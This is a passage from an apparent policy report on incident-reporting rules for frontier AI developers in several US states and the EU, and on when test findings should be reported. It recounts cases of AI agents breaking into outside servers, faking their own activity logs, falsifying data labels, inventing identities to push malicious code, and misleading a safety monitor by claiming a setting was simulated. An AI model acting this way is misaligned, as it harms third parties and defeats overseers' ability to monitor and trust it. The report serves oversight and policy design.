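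Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours run from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The act does not specify which applies if the two dates differ. The better reading is that the earlier date applies, because the part about reasonable belief would be pointless if a developer could wait for its own determination.

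Illinois avoided this ambiguity. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start only when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. The act defines such an incident the same way as the other two states' laws, including the evaluation exclusion. The governor signed the act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, although many of its duties begin a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the third state law built on the same template.

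Reasonable belief is a lower standard than certainty, but it applies to every part of the definition. An engineer who finds an altered log may reasonably believe within hours that the model deceived the company. The company may need much longer to judge whether the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the deadline arguably does not start until it has facts to support that belief too.

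### Deadlines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group that resembles the frontier developers covered by the state laws. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting deals only with Article 73, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out.

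The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that independent experts drafted, gives the details for providers covered by Article 55. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

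Under the code, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. The infrastructure deadline may be shorter because a failing power grid can go on causing damage while the company writes its report. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

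| Law or code | What the developer reports | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | "a determination" that one has occurred, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
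| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Developer "discovers" that it poses this risk | 24 hours | Suitable authority, such as the police |
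| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Company becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Same | 15 days | Same |

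The code also requires follow-up reports, whereas the state laws only allow a developer to amend its first one. Suppose a company learns on March 2 that its model helped cause a lasting failure of a regional power grid. Its first report is due on March 4. If the incident is still unresolved, the company must send an update by April 1 and at least every four weeks after that. If it resolves the incident on April 20, its final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due by June 19.

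Under the EU code, cybersecurity breaches include cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. A breach can count even if nobody is injured, so the code covers some losses of control that the state laws omit. The code has no exclusion for incidents during evaluations, but it has little need for one, because a staged test in which a model steals dummy files does not cause the harm that makes an incident serious. A near miss does not require its own incident report either. The code mentions near misses as background to a report on a related incident, and as a possible reason for a company to revise its account of its model.

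### How test findings can still reach an authority

Developers must also give authorities other documents, which may contain test findings. The most familiar in the United States is the transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A system card can serve as the report. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Smaller ones need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

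The developer decides much of what goes into these summaries. They cover the assessments that its own published safety framework calls for, and that framework must explain how the developer will judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The laws do not require equivalent thresholds for propensities, so a developer can comply without testing whether its model lies, unless its framework commits it to do so. It may also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what it removed and why where possible.

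A developer also does not have to publish a new transparency report for a finding made after release. It can wait until it releases its next model or substantially modifies the current one. The developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, normally every three months. Internal use matters because developers let their own models write code and run experiments, often before releasing them to the public. The frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, which is the closest the state laws come to requiring attention to propensities. If a staged test shows that a model tampers with logs, and the company includes this in its assessment of internal risk, the finding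 could appear in the next summary.

But the developer chooses how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary, and the laws require no test results or transcripts. In California, the developer can also switch to another reasonable schedule just by telling the state, while New York and Illinois must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential. California's bill would originally have made the underlying assessments public, but a late amendment replaced this with private summaries.

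Reporting under the EU's code is the most thorough. A company that signs the code must give the AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. For each relevant evaluation, the company must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The office receives the report without redactions, except any required by national security laws, so its staff can check the company's conclusions against some of the evidence.

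The company must also explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. If it later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, it must update the report. Examples include a change in the model's propensities, a near miss, and developments suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A test finding can qualify, even if the test was designed to produce it.

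Whether the result requires an update depends partly on what the company wrote at the start. If the invented developer had told the AI Office that its explanation would no longer hold once the model gave false assurances in more than 1 percent of such tasks, its 3 percent result would clearly require an update. If it had written only that the model should remain "broadly reliable", it could argue that the explanation still held despite the 12 false statements. The code asks developers for the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would fail, but does not require those conditions to be numerical.

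The update has no fixed deadline either. The company should complete it "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The company must then give the AI Office access within five business days of the update being "confirmed", meaning that it has received the necessary internal approvals. As with the EU's fast channel for urgent drug problems, the short deadline begins only after the company has made its decision.

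Suppose the invented developer released its model on November 2, 2026, and finishes analyzing the 400 tasks on February 1, 2027. It plans to release its next model in June. The finding could reach the authorities as follows:

- California, New York and Illinois will receive no incident report.
- They may learn of the finding from an internal-use summary at the end of March, if the developer uses the model itself and considers the false assurances relevant to catastrophic risk.
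- The public may read about it in June, if the transparency report for the new model mentions the old one.
- The EU's AI Office should receive an updated model report within a reasonable time, if the finding materially undermines the company's explanation.

As a backstop, the code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which in this case would mean by early May. But they can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed since the last one. A tendency that staff discover in February may have been there since November, so a reluctant company could use this wording to argue that only its knowledge of the model has changed. That would be a poor reading of a rule meant to keep the AI Office informed, and the separate duty to correct an inaccurate risk assessment might still apply.

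### What the public will learn

Outsiders can learn little about how often developers report incidents because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, and a developer may announce its own, but no one has to tell the public that a particular report exists.

Instead, the states will produce annual summaries that anonymize and combine the incidents they have reviewed. California's are to begin on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. Few companies train models on this scale, so officials may have to leave a lot out of each summary to keep readers from guessing which company was involved. As with the crash order, a year with no reports will be hard to interpret, because developers may have classified an incident as something else or the definition may have been too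 narrow to cover it.

The three laws also let each state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and developers may then comply with that instead. A federal duty to report test findings as well as incidents could qualify as stricter. A federal rule that copied the evaluation exclusion could qualify as equivalent, so a state's approval would not ensure that test findings were covered. Illinois could designate only federal rules that also require independent audits, and New York would still require copies of the incident reports.

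## Deciding which behavioral findings must be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's technical report. In late May, staff saw an agent using a software tool as an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the test. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test.

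A law could have required OpenAI to report at any of four points: when its agents did harm, when they behaved dangerously outside the test, when a test result crossed a threshold, or when staff began to investigate. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine US industries and similarly separated events, which harm someone or nearly do, from hazards, which are conditions of a system that can lead to such events once the system interacts with the outside world. Under these definitions, a propensity finding is evidence of a hazard.

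### Four possible triggers

Harm triggers most existing reporting requirements, including the crash reporting order, the rules for marketed drugs and most of California's list of critical safety incidents. Harm is usually easy to recognize, and someone outside the company often knows about it. For example, KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

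But the harm must be of a kind the law lists. A California official told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). A spokesperson for the same office added that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable general policy, but this incident involved agents that had escaped their developer's control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that they had also faked parts of their own activity logs. The test was meant to measure hacking, not log tampering, so California's evaluation exclusion arguably did not apply. OpenAI could still have argued that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

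One possible trigger for reporting is **dangerous behavior in real use**. California's deception category is a narrow version of this trigger, and carmakers' complaint counts, which include cases without injury, are a loose one. A broader version would have covered Waymo's taxis when they passed school buses without hitting anyone.

Deciding what counts as real use is difficult. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One agent wrote malicious code for a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent was being tested,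 but it targeted someone who was not part of the test. A law should therefore base the duty to report on whether the behavior reached people or systems outside the test, not on whether the model was on sale or a company was running an evaluation.

A developer also has to notice the behavior. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A monitor can also miss behavior because of what the model writes. Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the main public library of Python programs. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the setting was simulated.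 When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

**Lawmakers could require developers to report test results above a threshold.** The closest precedent is the rule that drug sponsors must report animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk, although that rule has no numerical threshold. A threshold of, say, 1 percent would cover the invented developer's 12 false statements. It might also have led to an earlier warning about agents like OpenAI's. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that a few months before the breach, METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests.

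This trigger misses any behavior that nobody tests for. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no solution within its scope. OpenAI built such a test only after the breach. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the incident, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model was not supposed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4 percent of attempts. The same test, run a few months earlier, would have given a clear warning.

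**Opening an internal investigation** could trigger a report. NHTSA has proposed this trigger for carmakers, in its list of open safety evaluations. For AI, it could have brought OpenAI's observations in May and June to an agency's attention before the breach, depending on what counts as opening an investigation. Staff who look at an alert and let a test continue may not think they have opened one. A useful definition would include any decision to keep a model running after staff have seen it break out of its limits. This trigger needs no threshold or proof, but it produces the weakest evidence, because many investigations will find a broken test or a misread log.

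| Trigger | Closest existing system | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Crash reporting order; marketed drugs; most AI incident laws | Deaths, injuries and major damage | All earlier warnings, and harm of a kind the law does not list |
| Dangerous behavior outside a test | California's deception category, in part | AISI's 10 runs; taxis passing school buses | Behavior seen only in tests, or not noticed |
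| Test result above a threshold | Animal and laboratory findings in drug trials, without a number | The 12 false statements | Tests nobody runs; rates below the threshold |
| Internal investigation | NHTSA's proposed list | Probably OpenAI's warnings in May and June | Concerns that staff never formally pursue |

Harm and dangerous behavior outside a test both justify an individual report because they have already affected someone else's systems. An open investigation fits better in a periodic list. Test results are harder to place because some deserve an urgent report but most do not.

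### What recent tests found

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for the behavior it had seen in July. It gave the model difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so no real systems were at risk. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent). Astra often asked the user for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

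Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, looked for subtler deception. In one of its six test environments, which simulated research into the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations after a falsification, Astra repeated the false claim to a human or failed to correct it. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 control trials in which the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

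Anthropic recreated its own incidents in a simulation. Its models attempted "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of information, but they could find it only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs, a gap too small to show that either is safer than the other.

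Two 2025 research efforts took a similar approach. OpenAI and Apollo tested models in dozens of scenarios for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among those that behaved this way. Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests placed models in extreme situations that could prompt them to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes.

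AISI's and Apollo's tests of Astra would be particularly useful to a regulator because each compares two versions of the same situation. A single alarming rate could come from an oddity in the setup, but a drop from 12 percent to 0.4 percent after a change in the instructions is evidence of when the model misbehaves.

### Twelve in 400, and none in 400

For the invented developer's 12 false statements in 400 tasks, the plausible range of about 1.7 to 5.2 percent comes from the Wilson interval, a standard way to allow for chance. If p is the observed rate, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

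(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The model gave false assurances in 12 of 400 test tasks, or 3%. If it performs a million such tasks a day for customers and the test rate carries over, it would give about 30,000 false assurances daily, with a plausible range of 17,000 to 52,000.

A test of a few hundred tasks can miss a behavior that is rare per task but frequent in daily use. If a model makes false statements at a true rate of r, the chance of seeing none in 400 independent tasks is (1 − r)^400. That chance is 5 percent when r is about 0.75 percent, so a developer that finds none in 400 tasks cannot rule out 7,500 false assurances a day with 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 clean tasks. Apollo's sample of 10,000 was large enough to catch label falsification at 0.17 percent, but a sample of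 400 would have had an even chance of missing it.

A law with a numerical threshold would have to specify which number to compare with it. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 percent and a developer must report only when the lower end of the confidence interval is above it. A developer with 12 false statements in 400 tasks would have to report, but one with 3 in 100 would not, because the smaller sample puts the lower end at about 1 percent. Developers could then avoid reporting by running small tests. If the law used the upper end instead, a developer with no false statements in 100 tasks would have to report, since the true rate could still be 3 percent. Using the observed rate avoids both problems, but a single false statement in 50 tasks would then trigger a report.

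The interval also assumes that the 400 tasks are independent. If the developer wrote ten scenarios and reworded each 40 times, it may have learned how the model behaves in only ten situations, and the real uncertainty is much greater.

No single percentage works as a reporting threshold for every behavior and every level of use. A rate of 0.4 percent is alarming when the model is attacking strangers' software but tolerable when it is overstating its confidence. A model that misbehaves in 3 percent of 1,000 daily tasks does so 30 times a day, while one that misbehaves in 0.1 percent of a million does so 1,000 times. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates exposure from the rate of harm per use so that people can tell a more dangerous system from one that is just used more.

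### Why test rates are hard to interpret

Small changes in wording can greatly alter a result, as AISI found with Astra. Anthropic found the same when it replayed the moment at which Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website and attacked it. In the unmodified replay, the model accessed or attacked the site about 69 percent of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but adding a banner that prohibited access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Because the rate varies this much for the same model at nearly the same moment, a developer that wanted to stay under a reporting threshold could choose wording that produces a low rate.

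Test settings also affect the measured rate. OpenAI measured the 55.4 percent rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Its launch announcement for Astra gives 48 percent for what appears to be the same test, presumably at another setting.

Broad audits can also rank models differently from targeted tests. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and better than that of most others. It judged Sonnet 5, a smaller model, less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models. But of the eight models tested in the recreated hacking exercise, Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of severe harm, at 12 percent, and Mythos 5 had by far the highest. Opus 5, which Anthropic had called its most aligned model yet based on its automated behavioral audit, had a rate of 31 percent. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking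 because the results depend on how its automated tester works. Still, its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

Evaluation awareness makes results even harder to interpret. Apollo found mentions of being tested in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at one high setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Given this and its three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. Awareness that a model does not write down is harder to measure. Anthropic stopped reporting full results from its blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 because the model so often recognized them as tests. The tests were also many variants of only three core scenarios, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025).

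A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's recreated exercise, the model said that the situation was fake in some way. The exercise was fake, which could be a reason to excuse the behavior, but Mythos 5 had said the same thing during the real incident, when it was connected to the real internet and had considerable evidence of that. A law that excused any misbehavior the model described as simulated would have excused that incident, one of the worst of the year.

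Even a sound test result may not predict behavior in use. Nine of AISI's ten problem runs in July involved Mythos 5. Those nine were about 21 percent of the model's 43 AISI runs with real internet access, compared with a rate of 82 percent in Anthropic's simulation. The tasks and the definitions of misconduct differed, and Anthropic's automated tester was trying to bring out bad behavior, so neither rate is wrong. Anthropic does not know how often customers create conditions that bring out such behavior, for example by giving a model an impossible task with unclear permissions.

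OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap by replaying 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. Astra produced a new final turn for each, while software simulated the results of its actions. A monitor flagged 34 of the replays, or 0.063 percent, for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one, Astra found a service's secret key and used it without permission to read internal messages. The monitor flagged 73 replays for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI showed another model each real record beside its simulated version and asked which was real, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replays, against 0.76 percent in the original work. The tasks also came from OpenAI's engineers, who are not typical customers.

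### Serious, unexpected and suspected

Drug sponsors face a similar problem with adverse events in trials, and they decide which ones to report using a three-part test that doesn't rely on a fixed percentage. The test needs some changes to work for AI.

A finding would be **serious** if the same behavior outside the test could plausibly kill or injure people, cause major damage, break into someone else's systems, or defeat the monitoring that would reveal any of these. The developer would judge the behavior by its likely consequences in use rather than in the test, where it usually causes no harm.

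A finding would be **unexpected** if the developer had not already disclosed it for that model at a similar severity and rate. The system card would take the place of the investigator brochure, and a vague warning in it would not count as disclosure. The card for Mythos 5 disclosed that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for users. Anthropic later judged the incidents more severe than anything in its cards, although not a new kind of misbehavior. That greater severity should make them unexpected, as it does for drug reactions. Similar behavior in another company's model should not make a finding expected.

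The term **suspected** needs the most adaptation. In a drug trial, the sponsor asks whether the drug caused the event. In an evaluation, the model did produce the behavior, so the developer should ask whether there is a reasonable possibility that it would do the same in use. Evidence could include a similar incident on the live internet, a result that persists when testers change the wording, or a difference between test and control runs. One or two cases might be enough for unusual behavior such as inventing identities to deceive a programmer, much as a single case of a rare skin reaction is enough for a drug. For common faults such as overstated confidence, the developer would need to compare rates.

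| Finding | Serious? | Unexpected? | Suspected? | Individual report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs | Yes | Yes, for this model | Yes; other models had done it on the live internet | Yes |
| Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | Depends on who relies on the data | Yes | Yes; none in 20,000 control runs | Borderline |
| Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs | Yes | Yes; its card had rated it the best yet on the standard audit | Yes, with doubt about the simulation | Yes |
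| Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs | Yes | Partly; the incidents were public but the rate was not | Yes | As an update |
| The invented model made 12 false statements in 400 tasks | Depends on what the checks protect | Yes, unless already disclosed | Yes, unless the test was faulty | If a missed check could injure someone |

The test gives fairly clear answers for the hacking findings, and those answers seem right. AISI's 2 runs in 500 would belong in the same report as the 60 in 499, although a 1 percent threshold would have left them out. The test works less well for dishonesty, which is dangerous mainly because of what people do when they rely on it. If researchers used labels to decide whether a model was safe to release, 17 runs in 10,000 with falsified labels could matter a great deal, but the same errors in a marketing survey would not. The invented developer may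 not know what its customers are checking, so it should probably assume that some are checking things like brakes and drug doses.

### Floods and false alarms

The first worry about requiring companies to report test results is that there would be too many reports. In OpenAI's replay of its own staff's tasks, its monitor put lesser flags on 13.62 percent of Astra's runs, or about 7,400. If each flagged run had to be reported, this one company's exercise would keep an agency busy for months.

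Each report should cover a finding about a model rather than a single run. The 34 severe flags would then produce at most a few reports, one for each kind of behavior, and a periodic summary would count the lesser flags. Few companies would have to report. If ten developers each released six models a year and each model produced five qualifying findings, the agency would get 300 reports a year, a tiny fraction of what the FDA's cancer office used to receive.

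Those numbers are guesses, and experience with drug reporting gives some reason to doubt them. Drug sponsors also had a three-part test, but they still over-reported because they feared liability. AI developers may soon have similar fears. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Defining "finding" will not entirely stop companies from splitting one finding into many reports out of fear, or combining many findings into one report to hide them.

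AI tools can help developers sort large volumes of records, but not perfectly. After its first disclosures, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no incidents of similar or greater severity beyond the four it already knew about. Its original, narrower search had missed one of those four.

The other objection is that many reports would describe artifacts of testing. Some artifacts are easy to remove. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs, a test of 400 runs will produce about four false positives, but an engineer can read 12 flagged records in an afternoon. Others take longer to rule out, and a developer's first explanation may be wrong. On July 30 Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe that their targets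 were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness also contributed, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. A law that required reports only after the developer had settled on an explanation would give developers a reason to choose the one they were more comfortable with.

The drug rules offer a partial answer, because sponsors report animal findings as suggestive evidence, not proof. A developer could likewise report a finding along with its doubts about it, and state how often the model appeared to recognize the test. Evaluation awareness alone should never keep a serious result out of a report, or developers could dismiss more and more bad results as models get better at recognizing tests.

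Toxicologists can compare the dose a rat received with the dose a patient will take, but AI testers have no such scale. They can say that a situation was artificial or that the automated tester pushed hard, but not whether it pushed twice or 100 times as hard as a real customer would. Replaying real tasks is the nearest substitute, but it works better for ordinary work than for the rare situations in which models have done the most damage. Until testers have something better, an agency will receive some reports whose rates neither it nor the developer can convert into a risk to the public.

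## Setting the start of the clock and the deadline

A law that defines which findings developers must report also has to set when each report is due. The start of the clock usually matters more than the number of days allowed. GM had five working days to report its faulty ignition switch, but that period did not begin until about ten years after its engineers knew that cars were stalling.

### Facts, notice and determination

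Companies in the three existing systems start counting at different points. A company with a drug on sale counts 15 days from what the eCFR calls "initial receipt of the information", meaning the minimum facts about one case. A company under the crash reporting order counts from notice, which is any information from any source, verified or not. Carmakers with a possible defect and drug sponsors with a worrying animal result count from when they themselves determine that they have something to report.

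A company can postpone a determination even without acting in bad faith, for example when a committee asks for one more study. The court ruling on GM's X-cars limits such delays only to the extent that NHTSA can reconstruct what the company knew.

The start of the clock is harder to put off when it depends on minimum facts, because staff only have to recognize those facts, not judge what they mean. But someone still has to look for them. Sidhu and colleagues describe safety monitors that review stored logs only periodically. If a developer ran such a monitor once a month, its model could misbehave on the 1st and nobody would know until the 30th.

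A notice rule closes that gap if data on a company's server count as notice, but it would then also start the clock for many false alarms. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs, a batch of 40 honest runs has a one-in-three chance of producing at least one flag. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people already have to sort and check large numbers of alerts, and that this burden may grow as the systems do. A company can also avoid notice by not collecting data, as Ford's BlueCruise crashes showed.

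FDA has tried two of these approaches for laboratory findings in drug trials. Under its older rule, a sponsor had 15 calendar days from first receiving an animal result that suggested a significant risk. FDA revised the timing in September 2010, according to *The Must-Haves of FDA and Common Rule Reporting Requirements* by Advarra, a company that reviews the ethics of trials. Under the current rule on eCFR, the 15 days begin when the sponsor determines that the result qualifies for reporting. For the rats with liver tumors, the older clock would have started by February instead of April. The change probably spared FDA some meaningless reports, but it also gave sponsors control over when the clock starts.

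The reporting rule for makers of medical devices is a useful compromise. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, they have five working days to report after becoming aware that an event calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A company that has begun preparing a fix would struggle to claim it didn't know one was needed. Waymo decided on October 30, 2025, to correct the software that drove its taxis past school buses. Under a similar rule, its notice would have been due by November 6, almost five weeks before it told NHTSA of the recall.

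### The 12 false statements on a calendar

Suppose the hypothetical developer, whose model lied about its safety checks in 12 of 400 test tasks, began with a trial batch of 40 tasks in January 2027. The table shows when it would have to report if an AI law adopted each system's deadline and its rule for when the clock starts.

| Date | What happens | Clock that starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
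| Friday, January 8 | An automated judge flags one run in the trial batch, but nobody reads it | Notice, as in the crash order: 5 calendar days | January 13 |
| Tuesday, January 12 | An engineer reads the record and sees that the model claimed a check it had not run | Minimum facts, as for a marketed drug: 15 calendar days | January 27 |
| Monday, February 1 | The repeat test finds 12 false statements in 400 tasks | None | None |
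| Thursday, February 18 | An internal review rules out a faulty test and concludes that the model needs correcting | Awareness that action is needed, as for a medical device: 5 working days | February 25 |
| Monday, March 8 | Managers decide that the behavior is a safety problem | Determination, as for an urgent EU drug problem: 3 working days | March 11 |
| Same | Same | Determination, as for a vehicle defect: 5 working days | March 15 |
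| Same | Same | Determination, as for an animal finding in a US drug trial: 15 calendar days | March 23 |
| Wednesday, March 31 | The quarter ends | Periodic filing, as for early warning data: 60 days | June 1 |

The periodic report would be due on May 30, but that is a Sunday and the next day is Memorial Day.

If the managers put off their decision until June 7, the three reports based on a determination would be due three months later, and the other deadlines would not change. A regulator could argue that the company should have made its determination on February 18, when the review ended, but only if the regulator knew about the review.

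The earliest report contains the least information. On January 13 the agency would receive one flag that nobody had checked. By January 27 it would know of one confirmed false statement in 40 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.4 to 13 percent. The repeat test narrows that range considerably, but it doesn't start the clock under any of these rules.

For most test findings, the minimum facts should include how often the behavior occurred. The clock would start when anyone working for the developer, including a contractor, knows which model misbehaved, what it did, under what conditions, and in how many of the total runs. For the hypothetical developer, that date is February 1. For behavior as grave as breaking into a stranger's server, a single run would be enough to start the clock.

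A developer could still delay the start by never repeating the test. A backstop would prevent this by starting the clock anyway if staff have neither explained nor repeated an odd result within 30 days of reading it. In this case, the clock would start on February 11. The law should also prevent repeat results from resetting the clock. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For deadlines, the safest answer is to treat each recurrence as an update to the first report, unless the new behavior is more severe.

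### How long a quarterly report can take

Periodic reports avoid arguments about when a company knew something, because the calendar sets the date, but they can be very late. The original early warning rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Due date of reports and other miscellaneous provisions*, gave manufacturers 30 days after the end of each quarter, extended to 60 days only for 2003, the first year of reporting. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2004) made the 60-day deadline permanent. For the van maker with the cracked brake hoses, the report for January to March is due on May 30, not April 30.

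A complaint the company receives on January 1 waits 89 days for the quarter to end and up to 60 more for the filing, so it may not reach NHTSA until May 30, 149 days later. The third and fourth quarters are slightly longer, so a complaint received on July 1 or October 1 can wait 151 days. If complaints arrive evenly through the quarter and the company files on the last day allowed, the average wait is about 105 days.

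The actual dates can be later still. The filing calendar on NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* web page gave manufacturers until June 3, 153 days after January 1, to submit data for the first quarter of 2026, and until June 17 to send copies of their own staff's field reports. If the agency then requests the documents behind a death or injury claim, NHTSA's *Manufacturer Portal Training* (2020) gives the company 30 days to send them. Even if NHTSA asked on the day a report arrived, it might not read the documents behind a January 1 claim until the end of June.

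A five-month wait is a nuisance for cars, which stay on the road for many years. AI models don't last as long. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At that pace, a developer would release about 12 models in 149 days. Google may not keep this up, and some of the improvements are small. Gemini 4 Neon scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' main index. A finding about one model may well apply to the next few. A quarterly report would then still be useful, but it would arrive after the developer had released several more models that may have the same fault.

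Use also accumulates quickly. At 3,000 false assurances a day, the invented developer's model would give about 447,000 in 149 days.

### Speed and accuracy

Those false assurances do not by themselves justify the shortest possible deadline, because a report does not stop them. The developer can correct the model without telling anyone, and an agency can help only by acting on the report, such as by warning hospitals or asking other developers to run the same test. The deadline should therefore depend partly on how soon the agency could act.

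NHTSA extended its deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five partly for this reason. A new AI office with a small staff will probably be slower to respond, at least to technical findings.

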